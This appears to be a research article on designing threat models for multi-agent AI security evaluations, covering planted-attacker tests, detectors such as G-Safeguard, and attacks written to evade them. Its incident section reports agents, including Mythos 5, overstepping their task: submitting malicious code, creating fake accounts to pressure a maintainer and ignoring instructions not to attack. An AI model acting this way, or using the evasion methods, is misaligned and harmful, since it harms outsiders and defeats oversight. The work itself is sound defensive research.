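# Realistic threat models for multi-agent AI security evaluations

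## The standard test: one malicious agent planted in a team

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes or delegated tasks. An agent is usually a large language model with a role, a memory of earlier exchanges and tools such as web search or the ability to run code. Developers put agents into teams so that each can specialise, but a false or hostile message that reaches one agent can then spread to the rest. Security evaluations measure how far such a message spreads and how well a defence stops it.

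*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems by how agents interact rather than by the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model count as two if others can address them separately and the output of each can change what the other does. A single agent that answers a question ten times and keeps the most common answer does not meet the definition.

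A coding team might have seven agents: a planner that splits a feature request into tasks, three programmers that write the code, a reviewer that reads it, a tester that runs it, and a lead that merges the result. The team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it, starting with the planner and ending with the lead. In a star, every other agent exchanges messages only with the lead. Researchers also test trees and random graphs. Topology matters because it determines how many steps a bad message takes to reach the agent that can act on it.

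Any of the seven can cause a fault, which is a departure from correct behaviour through error or malice. For example, one programmer may misremember how a library works, while another may be controlled by an outsider who wants a back door in the product. A threat model specifies who or what can go wrong, with what access, knowledge, budget and persistence, and what the team has to protect. A defence is a mechanism that finds faulty agents or messages, or limits the damage they do.

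The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. The rate means little unless readers know what it counts. In the coding team, it could be the share of runs in which the lead merges the back door or the share of agents that approve it. An attacker that persuades two colleagues to approve the back door raises the second rate, even if the lead rejects the change.

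### How the test runs

Researchers have tested most published defences for such teams with some version of the planted-attacker test, in which the experimenter gives malicious instructions to a fixed set of agents for the whole run. The test starts with questions whose answers the experimenter already knows, often from one of three collections: CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school-level maths word problems).

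The experimenter then instructs most agents to work on the question together and gives one or more a malicious instruction, typically to persuade the others of a wrong answer. Every agent gives a first answer. In each round of discussion, an agent reads the latest replies from the agents linked to it and writes a new reply. After a set number of rounds, usually three, the answer with the most votes becomes the team's answer.

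The experimenter scores whether the team, or each agent in it, ended with the right answer, and whether the defence flagged the agents that really were malicious.

Much of the attack's difficulty depends on the number of planted agents, even before any defence is added. In a seven-agent team that decides by majority vote, a wrong answer needs four votes, so a single attacker must persuade three honest agents, while three attackers need to persuade only one.

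### G-Safeguard, the usual point of comparison

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on a defence that many later papers use for comparison. It used three attacks, which differ in what the attacker controls. In prompt injection, the attacker controls an agent's instructions. In the tool attack, the attacker controls text that a tool returns, and the planted agent passes the instruction hidden in that text to the other agents. The cases come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of hostile tool outputs, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o-mini had resisted. In the memory attack, the attacker controls what an agent has stored. The paper labels this agent an attacker even though it has no hostile goal and argues for its conclusion because it takes false material as evidence.

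The defence runs at the end of every round. It converts each agent's replies so far, and each message between two agents, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These form a graph with agents as nodes and messages as links. A graph neural network, a model that updates each node's numbers based on its neighbours, then outputs the probability *p* that each agent is an attacker. The defence cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so from the next round on they can receive messages but not send them.

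To train the detector, the researchers needed conversations in which they knew the culprits, and planting the attackers gave them exactly that. Each agent has a label *y*, which is 1 for an attacker and 0 for anyone else. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over agents and rounds, of

−[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ],

a quantity that grows steeply when the network is confident and wrong. For an attacker only the first term counts, and the loss falls as *p* approaches 1; for an honest agent only the other term counts, and the loss falls as *p* approaches 0. The training conversations came from teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. For the prompt attack, the researchers sampled 800 combinations of a question and a communication graph, with between a fifth and all of the possible links in place.

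Team size is less clear. Wang and colleagues report eight agents for the training data in one experiment, on scaling to larger teams, and give no attacker count for their main results. The count comes from *BlindGuard*, a later paper by Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who planted exactly three attackers and described this as following G-Safeguard.

The main results cover five language models, all from 2024, in four topologies. After three rounds, the defence had lowered the attack success rate under prompt injection by about 21 percentage points on CSQA and 22 on MMLU, and under the tool attack by about 13 points. Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 16 points for the memory attack, but one entry in that average is given as a drop of 33.58 points when the two values it compares are only about 8 points apart. Correcting that entry lowers the average to 15.

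Their attack success rate is the share of agents whose output is malicious or wrong. For GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain it came out as follows, in percent:

| Attack and question set | First answers | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 29 | 46 | 28 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 20 | 34 | 22 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 11 | 15 | 10 |
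| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 9 | 18 | 10 |

In every row, discussion made things worse, and the defence brought the share back to roughly its starting level. This is the result one would hope for from a mechanism that silences malicious agents, since it stops their influence from spreading but doesn't correct the other agents' own mistakes. The attackers had little effect on the mathematics problems, with or without the defence.

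The defence's effect varied widely around the average. The largest improvement was for DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star topology, where the rate on CSQA fell from 74 percent to 29 percent. Under the tool attack, teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents did worse with the defence than without it in all four topologies. In the scaling experiment, a detector trained on eight-agent teams cut the rate in a 65-agent team from 51 percent to 12 percent.

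### The same set-up in later work

Miao and colleagues kept the benchmarks, the topologies and the three rounds, but changed how the detector learns. Their detector, BlindGuard, trains only on normal conversations because labelled examples of attackers are scarce outside the laboratory. During training, it randomly distorts the numerical representations of some agents and learns to identify which ones it distorted. In use, it scores each agent by how much that agent differs from the rest of the team.

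Miao and colleagues used AUC to measure how well G-Safeguard and BlindGuard pick out planted agents. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest agent; guessing gives 50 percent. G-Safeguard scored between 94 and 100 percent across all attacks and topologies, while BlindGuard, trained without labels, scored between 60 and 94 percent. The researchers treat G-Safeguard as an upper bound because its training included labelled attackers.

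BlindGuard does use one piece of inside information, the number of attackers. It flags the three most suspicious agents because, as Miao and colleagues explain, every test scenario contains exactly three attackers. They also tested a version that flags any agent scoring above a fixed threshold. With this version, the success rate of the memory attack with CSQA questions rose from 9 to 15 percent in the random topology and from 9 to 16 percent in the star, but barely changed in the chain and the tree.

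*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attacks, prompts and agent-level success rate as G-Safeguard, again over three rounds, and adds the accuracy of the majority vote. Its contribution is to distinguish infected agents from attackers and benign agents. Infected agents were not planted, answered correctly at the start and later changed to a wrong answer. INFA-GUARD replaces suspected attackers with copies of a benign agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of suspected infected agents. With GPT-4o-mini agents in random topologies, under prompt injection on CSQA, the majority vote was right 42 percent of the time without a defence, 68 percent with G-Safeguard and 77 percent with INFA-GUARD.

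This scheme has no separate category for an honest agent that was wrong from its first answer. Such an agent does not fit the definition of infected, and nobody planted it.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) follows the settings of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard for attacks on individual agents. It also goes beyond the planted insider by adding an attacker who tampers with a message between two honest agents. SAIGuard estimates a message's effect on the whole team before delivery, and cleans or regenerates the message instead of cutting off the sender.

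Researchers have also applied this design to tasks other than quiz questions. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests four-agent teams with tools in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. In one of the six attack types, only one agent's instructions are altered; in two others, several altered agents collude or contradict one another. Each field has ten attack cases per type, plus twenty harmless tasks to check whether the team can still do its job. These tasks are closer to office work, but the experimenter still chooses in advance which agent is compromised.

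### What the design fixes in advance, and what that buys

The standard test fixes several conditions before the coding team exchanges its first message. Every attacked run includes an attacker that is compromised from start to finish, even when an attack would not be useful. The other agents are honest, meaning that nobody has tampered with them. The team's membership and the attack stay the same whatever the defence does.

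An "honest" agent can still be wrong. The column of first answers above shows that a fair share of agents can be wrong before the discussion starts. The labels don't record these mistakes, so in G-Safeguard's training data an agent that makes an innocent mistake is simply a non-attacker.

In return for these restrictions, the experimenter knows for certain which agent did what, so every flag can be scored as right or wrong. This knowledge also provides the labels needed to train a detector. In a live system, nobody may ever learn whether an odd reply came from an intruder or a confused model.

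The test is also quick and easy to run. Software can grade multiple-choice answers, and Miao and colleagues found that three rounds of discussion on one question took about half a minute. At that pace, 800 questions run one after another take about seven hours.

The standard test can also expose weak defences, which is a fair reason to keep it. If a defence does no better than no defence against a persistent saboteur in a small, closed team, there is little reason to trust it in a larger one. Zhou and colleagues tested six earlier methods under the same conditions as their own. Under prompt injection on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini agents, 41 percent of agents in undefended teams ended up wrong or malicious. The figure was 42 percent with AgentXposed-Guide, which tries to persuade suspected agents to return to their task, and 17.5 percent with G-Safeguard.

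Results from this test vary between papers, which makes repeatability a weaker benefit than it looks. Three of these papers report nominally the same condition: GPT-4o-mini agents, random topology, prompt injection on CSQA, three rounds and no defence. The attack success rate is 54 percent in Wang and colleagues, 42 percent in Miao and colleagues and 59 percent in Zhou and colleagues. Differences in question samples, random graphs and team sizes probably account for much of the gap. This variation doesn't undermine comparisons between defences within one paper, but it makes comparisons across papers unreliable, since the undefended baselines alone differ by up to 17 points.

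### How common fixed designs are

In a review that appeared in September 2026, Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their collection whose main contribution is a security evaluation. They left out papers that mainly propose a defence, such as G-Safeguard and its successors. In 42 of the 44, the team's members stay the same throughout. The other two let agents create new agents during a run, within limits and under a single administrator.

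Of the 44 works, 34 consider an attacker who controls a member of the team. Of those, 21 consider no other kind of attacker, such as an outsider who plants hostile content, a user who abuses the system or someone who controls shared infrastructure. Not all 34 plant an attacker in the way described here. Ten of the 44 works use deception games or negotiations, where hiding one's aims can be part of the rules, so 34 is only a rough estimate of how many use this exact procedure.

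The audit also found that many evaluations lack a single-agent comparison. Twenty-one works study a failure that could also occur in an agent working alone, but only six of them run the single-agent version. Without it, a high attack success rate may mostly reflect how easily the model is misled rather than how the agents interact. The tool attack in G-Safeguard comes close to having this control, because Wang and colleagues had already discarded the cases that worked on GPT-4o-mini.

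Many of the 44 works omit basic facts about the team. Thirty-eight describe the topology and 32 name or describe the models, but only 18 give the exact number of agents. Readers of the other 26 cannot work out what share of the team an attacker controlled.

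## Why a defence can pass that test and still fail

A planted attacker has instructions that its teammates don't, and they change how it writes as well as what it argues for. Suppose an experimenter tells one programmer in the coding team to get a back door approved. That agent may write long, insistent messages about one change while its colleagues exchange short notes about their tasks. A detector trained on such conversations can score well by flagging long, insistent messages. It would then miss an intruder who writes like everyone else, and it might silence a reviewer who writes insistently about a real bug.

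An attacker's signature is its recognisable style. In the standard test, the signature and the malice always appear together, so a high score doesn't show whether the detector has learned to recognise the signature or the malice.

G-Safeguard is exposed to this problem because it reads messages only as embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, and because it was trained and tested on the same kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that it learned more than the habits of one model. After training on GPT-4o-mini teams, it recognised memory attacks with more than 75 percent accuracy in most teams built on other models. But those teams faced the same kind of attack, so it could still have been relying on that attack's signature.

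A detector trained without labelled attackers can still fail. Miao and colleagues criticise supervised detectors for learning one type of malicious behaviour, but their own detector, BlindGuard, assumes that an attacked agent's replies differ significantly from normal ones. An attacker whose replies stay close to normal breaks that assumption.

### Attackers that write like their colleagues

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested what happens when the signature weakens. Their agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B or GPT-4o-mini and were connected in a star, a chain or a sparse random graph. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The defences were G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, which models the conversation as a graph that changes over time and flags agents and messages that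 don't fit the usual pattern.

As in the standard test, the attacker controlled an agent's instructions from the start. The researchers compared the "obvious" attack of earlier papers with three attacks they call Slow Drift, Benign Wrapper and Chaos Seeding, which all keep the attacker's messages close to benign ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked that closeness by measuring the average distance between the embeddings of different agents' messages, where a smaller distance means more similar messages. These figures, like those in the next table, come from Llama-3.1-8B teams answering MMLU questions.

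| Attack | Honest agents that agree | Honest agents that disagree | Attacker and honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign Wrapper | 0.106 | 0.162 | 0.156 |
| Slow Drift | 0.107 | 0.152 | 0.176 |
| Chaos Seeding | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.205 |
| Obvious | 0.114 | 0.198 | 0.236 |

Under the obvious attack, the attacker was further from the honest agents than two disagreeing honest agents were from each other, but under Benign Wrapper and Chaos Seeding it was closer. In those two attacks, a detector that uses only distance has no basis for flagging the attacker over an honest agent that disagrees.

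The table shows how this affected the defences, measured by the percentage of questions the team answered correctly. The last column covers Zhang and colleagues' own filter, which withholds or discounts a message when the model that wrote it gave low probabilities to its own words.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
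| Obvious | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Slow Drift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard raised the team's accuracy from 21.4 to 42.4 percent under the obvious attack, but under Benign Wrapper it lowered accuracy from 39.6 percent with no defence to 30.2 percent. It raised accuracy by 7 and 4 points under the other two near-benign attacks, while GUARDIAN lowered it under all three.

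Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detectors either missed the attacker or cut off honest agents. A team whose detector misses the attacker should do about as well as a team with no defence, so the losses probably come from false isolation, the removal of honest agents.

The study also measured how well embeddings separated attackers from honest agents in each round. The scores appear to be AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing. Between the first and third rounds, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.90 for the obvious attack and from 0.60 to 0.50 for the near-benign attacks. By the third round, honest agents had begun to repeat the attacker's points, which made everyone's messages more alike.

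Teams with more links between agents mixed faster. In the comparison of topologies, the attacker got its chosen answer in 18 percent of cases when the agents were arranged in a chain and 48 percent when every agent could message every other. A detector that needs several rounds of evidence may therefore find less evidence the longer it waits.

### Why the boundary can be loose

A detector of this kind scores each message and accepts those above a threshold. In training, honest messages lie in one region and the attackers' messages in another, with a wide gap between them. Any boundary that runs through the gap classifies every training example correctly. The training loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples move further from the threshold, which favours a large margin on both sides. Because the gap contains no training examples, no error can move the boundary closer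 to the honest messages.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this leaves room for an attacker. Suppose every honest message scores at least γ above the threshold, and the score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between embeddings. Any message whose embedding is within γ/*L* of an honest one's must then pass. If γ were 2 and *L* were 10, for example, any message within 0.2 of an honest one would pass, whatever instructions it contained for the other agents.

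The theorem applies to any smooth score with a margin, including one trained on difficult examples. It explains how the failure can happen, but it doesn't give the width of the accepted region in G-Safeguard, and only experiments can measure how often the failure occurs. Adding near-benign attackers to the training data should tighten the boundary, but a detector that uses only embeddings still can't reliably distinguish a hostile message from an honest one if their embeddings are nearly the same.

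### What stealth costs the attacker

The obvious attack did far more damage to the undefended team, leaving accuracy at 21.4 percent. The near-benign attacks, in which the attacker wrote like its colleagues, left it between 36.6 and 40.2 percent. That is 15 to 19 points less damage, so a defence that forces attackers to be subtle reduces the harm even if it never catches them.

One way to account for this is to let the attacker pick the most damaging of the four attacks. Without a defence, it would pick the obvious attack and leave the team at 21.4 percent. If the team used G-Safeguard, the attacker would switch to Benign Wrapper and leave the team at 30.2 percent. The defence then improves the result by about 9 points, less than half of the 21-point improvement against the obvious attack alone.

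Making an attack harder to detect doesn't always make it less effective. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) studied detectors that look for hostile instructions hidden in documents. When the hostile text matched the document around it, detection fell from 93.8 to 9.7 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and from 100 to 55.6 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The matched text influenced a single Llama agent less often than the obvious text did (12 percent of trials against 19), but it influenced Gemini more often (66 percent against 55).

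Pai proposes reporting the difference between the two detection rates as a separate measure. Nearly all the misses came with high confidence, so sending only the uncertain cases to a human would not have helped much. Showing the detector three examples of matched text raised Gemini's detection rate to 90 percent but Llama's to only 19 percent.

A defence's effect also depends on the model and the task. G-Safeguard raised average accuracy across the three near-benign attacks in six of the nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested, although two of those gains were half a point or less. It raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points for all three models on GSM8K, but lowered it from 38.3 to 23.3 percent for Llama on BBH. GUARDIAN lowered average accuracy in seven of the nine combinations.

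The confidence filter beat both defences in every combination, but the near-benign attacks weren't built to defeat it. The researchers designed them to stay close to honest messages in embedding space, which didn't require the attacker's model to be confident. An attack built to defeat the filter would be a fairer test. The confidence signal also weakened over time, falling from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third when the team ran without filtering.

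*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), another ICML paper, reports more favourable results for G-Safeguard. Xu, Tan and colleagues attacked teams running on gpt-oss-20b with inputs formatted and worded like ordinary questions. On CSQA, G-Safeguard cut the attack success rate from 91 to 19 percent, with an AUC of 94 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attackers found, was 0.74 out of 1. In teams where agents worked at their own pace instead of in fixed rounds, F1 fell to 0.46.

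Xu and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence, which reads the model's internal activations, so they had no obvious reason to overstate G-Safeguard's performance. Their result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues because the two studies disguised different things. Xu and colleagues disguised the input to the compromised agent, but the agent's own messages, which G-Safeguard reads, could still show signs of the attack.

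### Agents that hide their intentions

The evidence so far mostly concerns detectors that read embeddings, but in *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a detector that works differently. They placed one malicious agent at a random position in a team of GPT-4o-mini agents and had it stay fluent, cooperative and in role while trying to steer the team to an inferior answer, get a false claim accepted, shift the team to a different question, or waste time. They ran 100 questions from each of six datasets in centralised, decentralised and layered teams.

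The damage was largest on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In decentralised teams, accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent when the agent shifted the question and to 55 percent when it spread a false claim. In layered teams, accuracy fell from 76 percent to 62 percent at worst. On MMLU, the largest drop in any team structure was 14 points.

The time-wasting agent barely changed accuracy on most tasks, but it raised the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) by 68 percent in decentralised teams on MMLU. An evaluation that scores only correct answers would show almost no effect from the attack there.

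Xie and colleagues then tested their own detector, AgentXposed, which infers personality traits from what each agent writes and asks probing questions of agents whose profile shifts. F1 ranged from 65 to 81 percent across the four kinds of hidden agent and the three team structures. For comparison, they also tested it on two undisguised attacks: confident false statements, and an agent with an openly manipulative personality. In centralised teams, F1 was above 89 percent for both, against 67 to 78 percent for the hidden agents. Testing only undisguised attackers would have made AgentXposed look considerably better than it was.

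Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off in which subtler agents are harder to detect but do less harm. The time-wasting agent fits this well, since it was the hardest to detect and did the least harm to accuracy. The rest of the evidence is weaker because they tested detection only on MMLU conversations, while the worst damage occurred on HumanEval, and their accuracy tests left out the undisguised attacks. Their results therefore can't be used to measure how much hiding reduces the harm an agent does.

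The defence also has to respond well once it has found the agent. Removing the flagged agent improved accuracy by around 10 points in several settings but lowered it on HumanEval in all three structures, perhaps because the team had one fewer agent to do the work. Trying to persuade the agent to return to its role improved HumanEval results by 2 to 4 points. In the coding team, cutting off a compromised tester may stop the attack but leave no agent to run the code.

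### The same defences in a recommender system

A defence may also depend on the kind of team used to test it. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt G-Safeguard and BlindGuard for a film recommender in which each user and each film has its own agent. User agents remember preferences and film agents keep a description. Both update these memories after they interact and carry them into later interactions. This differs from a quiz team in which every agent does the same job.

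The system had 100 user agents and 50 to 200 film agents. In the main experiments, a quarter of each group were attackers that tried to spread an unusual concept. A language model judged how many of the other agents had the concept in memory. The researchers varied how many films a user considered at once, from one to three, and how much users' film histories overlapped.

G-Safeguard reduced contamination among user agents in every configuration, but it made almost no difference among film agents in the sparsest configurations, those with the largest catalogue or with one film considered at a time. BlindGuard gave users moderate protection in most settings but gave films little, except in the smallest, most densely shared catalogue. Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard works poorly for film agents because they have very different numbers of contacts, which makes it hard to learn what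 a normal film agent looks like. A single success rate for the whole system would have hidden this difference between users and films.

Both defences partly succeeded, but the study tested their methods rather than the original trained detectors. The researchers rebuilt G-Safeguard's graph for users and films and trained it on new labelled data, and they replaced part of BlindGuard. They still planted fixed attackers, so a recognisable signature could have helped the defences here too. The study used one dataset and did not test statistical significance across repeated runs. It also didn't measure whether the recommendations stayed good while a defence was active, and a defence that protects users by cutting them off from useful information would be little improvement.

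### Does a simple style classifier do as well?

To check for the signature problem without designing a new attack, an evaluator can train a deliberately crude classifier on the same conversations and see whether it performs as well as the defence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state to decide whether a request is malicious. The probes scored above 98 percent on data like their training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95. On unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the probes often caught fewer than a third.

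*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on its own detectors. The attack spread fragments of a hostile payload across tool outputs that several agents received. A classifier with ten simple features reached an F1 of 0.71, but about 60 percent of its feature importance came from the average length of those outputs. Another classifier's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.12 when the researchers removed the two length features.

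They also rewrote the fragments to look like ordinary words and retrained the detectors. The detector that read the whole run so far caught 99.5 percent of successful attacks before the rewrite and 44.4 percent after it. Both figures are for a target of 1 percent false alarms, with length withheld.

For a team of agents, the check could run as follows:

1. Take the conversations used to test the defence and split them by question, so that no question appears in both the training and test sets.
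2. Train a simple classifier on message length, punctuation and common word pairs. Leave out the answer each agent chose and any information about who is connected to whom.
3. Set the classifier and the defence to the same false-alarm rate, then compare how many attackers each one finds.
4. Repeat the comparison on a different task or a differently worded attack, without retraining either of them.

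If the crude classifier does as well as the defence, the test offers no evidence that the defence detects anything beyond style. The defence might not rely on style, though, since two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. If the defence does clearly better, it detects something that the crude features miss, but that could be a subtler kind of style.

Two further checks, both adapted from the work on probes, can help settle the matter. In that work, researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, and the probes still classed most of the requests as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless requests, the probes classed 83 to 100 percent of them correctly.

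The evaluator can ask an honest agent in the team to argue for a correct answer in the attacker's style, and count how often the defence flags that agent. The evaluator can also rewrite the attacker's messages in the style of the other agents and run the attack again. If the rewritten messages still mislead the team but the defence no longer flags the attacker, the defence's original score depended on the attacker's style.

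## Deriving the threat model from the deployed system

To derive a threat model from the deployed system, an evaluator lists the system's parts, decides what needs protection, and asks how each part could go wrong. This avoids copying the attacker from an earlier paper, along with that paper's assumptions about who can do what.

### Listing the parts and what they can reach

For the coding team, the list starts with the seven agents and the model each one runs on, since agents that share a model may make the same mistakes. It then covers every source of text that reaches an agent, such as feature requests, documentation, web pages and tool outputs, and any shared memory or files. It ends with each agent's tools and permissions. For example, a programmer might be able to install packages, while only the lead can merge code.

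An agent without permissions can still cause harm through agents that have them. The planner may have no tools, but if the lead acts on its plan, text that misleads the planner can result in a merge. Yang and colleagues point out that the damage depends on how much authority an attacker can reach through other agents. To determine this, the evaluator can follow the messages from each source of text to every action that would be hard to undo.

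The evaluator must also write down what the system has to protect. Yang and colleagues count lower accuracy or changed behaviour as a security failure only when it violates a stated property. Suitable properties include that no unreviewed code reaches the main branch, that the signing key never leaves the build server, and that the team can still ship an urgent fix within a day. "The team writes good code" is too vague. Accuracy on quiz questions doesn't measure any of the three suitable properties, and each needs a different measurement.

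Many faults can occur without an attacker. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes additions to a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. The additions include several failures that arise between legitimate agents, and the middle column below applies some of these to the coding team.

| Part | How it could fail without an attacker | How an attacker could use it |
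|---|---|---|
| Planner | Restates the request slightly wrong, so the others build the wrong thing | Hide instructions in a feature request |
| Programmer | Calls a library function that doesn't exist | Take over its instructions |
| Reviewer | Accepts code because the same programmer was right before | Win it over with confident messages |
| Tester | Inherits permission to change code it should only test | Plant hostile text in a tool's output |
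| Lead | Overrides the reviewer's objection | Have several controlled agents approve a change |
| Shared memory | Keeps a decision that is out of date | Store a false fact for later runs |
| Message filter | Removes a detail that the next agent needs | Alter or hide messages |

The list includes the message filter because a defence is also part of the system. A filter that rewrites messages can cause errors even when there is no attack, and a test that includes only attacked runs won't reveal them.

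### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions:

- An **external** attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page that a programmer might open.
- A **user-level** attacker works through the ordinary interface, for example by submitting a feature request.
- A **member** attacker controls one or more of the agents.
- An **infrastructure** attacker controls something the agents share, such as the message router, the memory store or the defence itself.

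The planted-attacker test covers the member position, so it may be the wrong first test for a team whose agents all run on one company's servers but read public web pages every day.

These positions describe where an attack enters but not what the attacker can do from there, so two attackers in the same position may need separate entries. One external attacker might control a single comment on a public forum, while another controls a package that the team installs.

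*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six kinds of actor that a team can check its threat model against: developers, operators, users, peer agents, suppliers and the environment. Suppliers are easy to forget because a tampered model or software package may already be in place when the team starts work, and the agent that uses it may behave normally until some condition triggers the fault.

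### Honest agents can carry out an attack

Suppose a programmer in the coding team opens a web page to learn how a library works. The page contains hostile instructions, which the programmer includes in its summary. The lead treats the summary as a report from a colleague and asks the tester to run the recommended code. Nobody has tampered with any of the three agents, but the attacker's code now runs on the company's server.

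In 2025, researchers tested this kind of hijacking on several multi-agent frameworks. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, web content led the system to execute arbitrary malicious code in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the orchestrator, the component that decides which agent acts next. Some combinations of model and orchestrator reached 100 percent. The attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused harmful actions, so testing each agent alone would have missed the problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the percentages may not hold for current models.

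Yang and colleagues explain why by following a hijacking attack from start to finish. The system may accept the input legitimately, the intermediate task may look reasonable, and the final action may be within the requesting agent's authority. The violation is clear only to someone who can see where the instruction came from and what authority it gained along the way.

When the attack comes from a web page that a programmer agent reads, there is no malicious agent for a defence to find. If a test asks the defence to find one and it isolates the programmer, the evaluator could score the result as a success or as a false isolation. Isolation may stop the attack in this run, but the page can still affect the next agent that opens it. It is better to test the route from the hostile content to the harmful action. To do this, the evaluator controls only the page, records the origin of each instruction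 that agents pass on, and checks whether the action takes place.

### Harm from an agent nobody planted

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge that required finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

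According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

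UK AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistent pursuit of the task. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but its instructions did not rule out using the internet in this way or manipulating people. In some runs, a configuration error had made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the information it needed.

In October, the institute followed up with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools so that the model's actions had no real effect. They resumed the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section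 explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly, and once about four of the additions were in place, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator therefore can't rule out this kind of fault by asking an agent whether it would respect a limit. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test.

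A defence that looks for stated bad intentions would also have missed many of these cases. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, and that reasoning often came with a claim that the targets were simulated.

AISI cautions that the conditions were unusual and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agents were also working separately on the same challenge, so the incident is weaker evidence about teams. Even so, one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. GitHub therefore connected runs that the evaluators had set up separately. A list of shared memory should include external places where agents can both read and write.

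The network configuration also belongs on the list. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude models ran cybersecurity tests after being told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

To test for this kind of fault, an evaluator can give an agent an ordinary but difficult task in a sealed environment, make a forbidden shortcut available, and record what the agent does. The label then applies to the action rather than the agent, since the same agent may behave properly in most runs.

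### The worksheet

Yang and colleagues require a threat model to state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and what the system protects. Chu uses position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Neither has a separate field for budget, which matters because a defence that withstands one attempt may fail against a hundred. The worksheet below adds budget and the number of agents, and describes three possible threats to the coding team.

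| Field | Hostile web page | Controlled programmer | Agent that oversteps its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | External | Member | Member, with no attacker |
| Access | Text on one page that programmers may open | One agent's messages and tools | All tools and connections the agent already has |
| Knowledge | Public documentation about the framework | Team roles and topology, but not the defence's settings | Whatever the agent can read during the task |
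| Budget | Ten versions of the page | Thirty messages in one run | The run's limits on time and tokens |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the page and anything stored from it | The whole run | Until the task is solved or the run ends |
| Number of agents | None at the start | One | One, or several that share a model |
| Goal | Run code on the build server | Get a back door merged | Finish the assigned task |
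| What needs protection | The build server | The main branch | People and systems outside the task |

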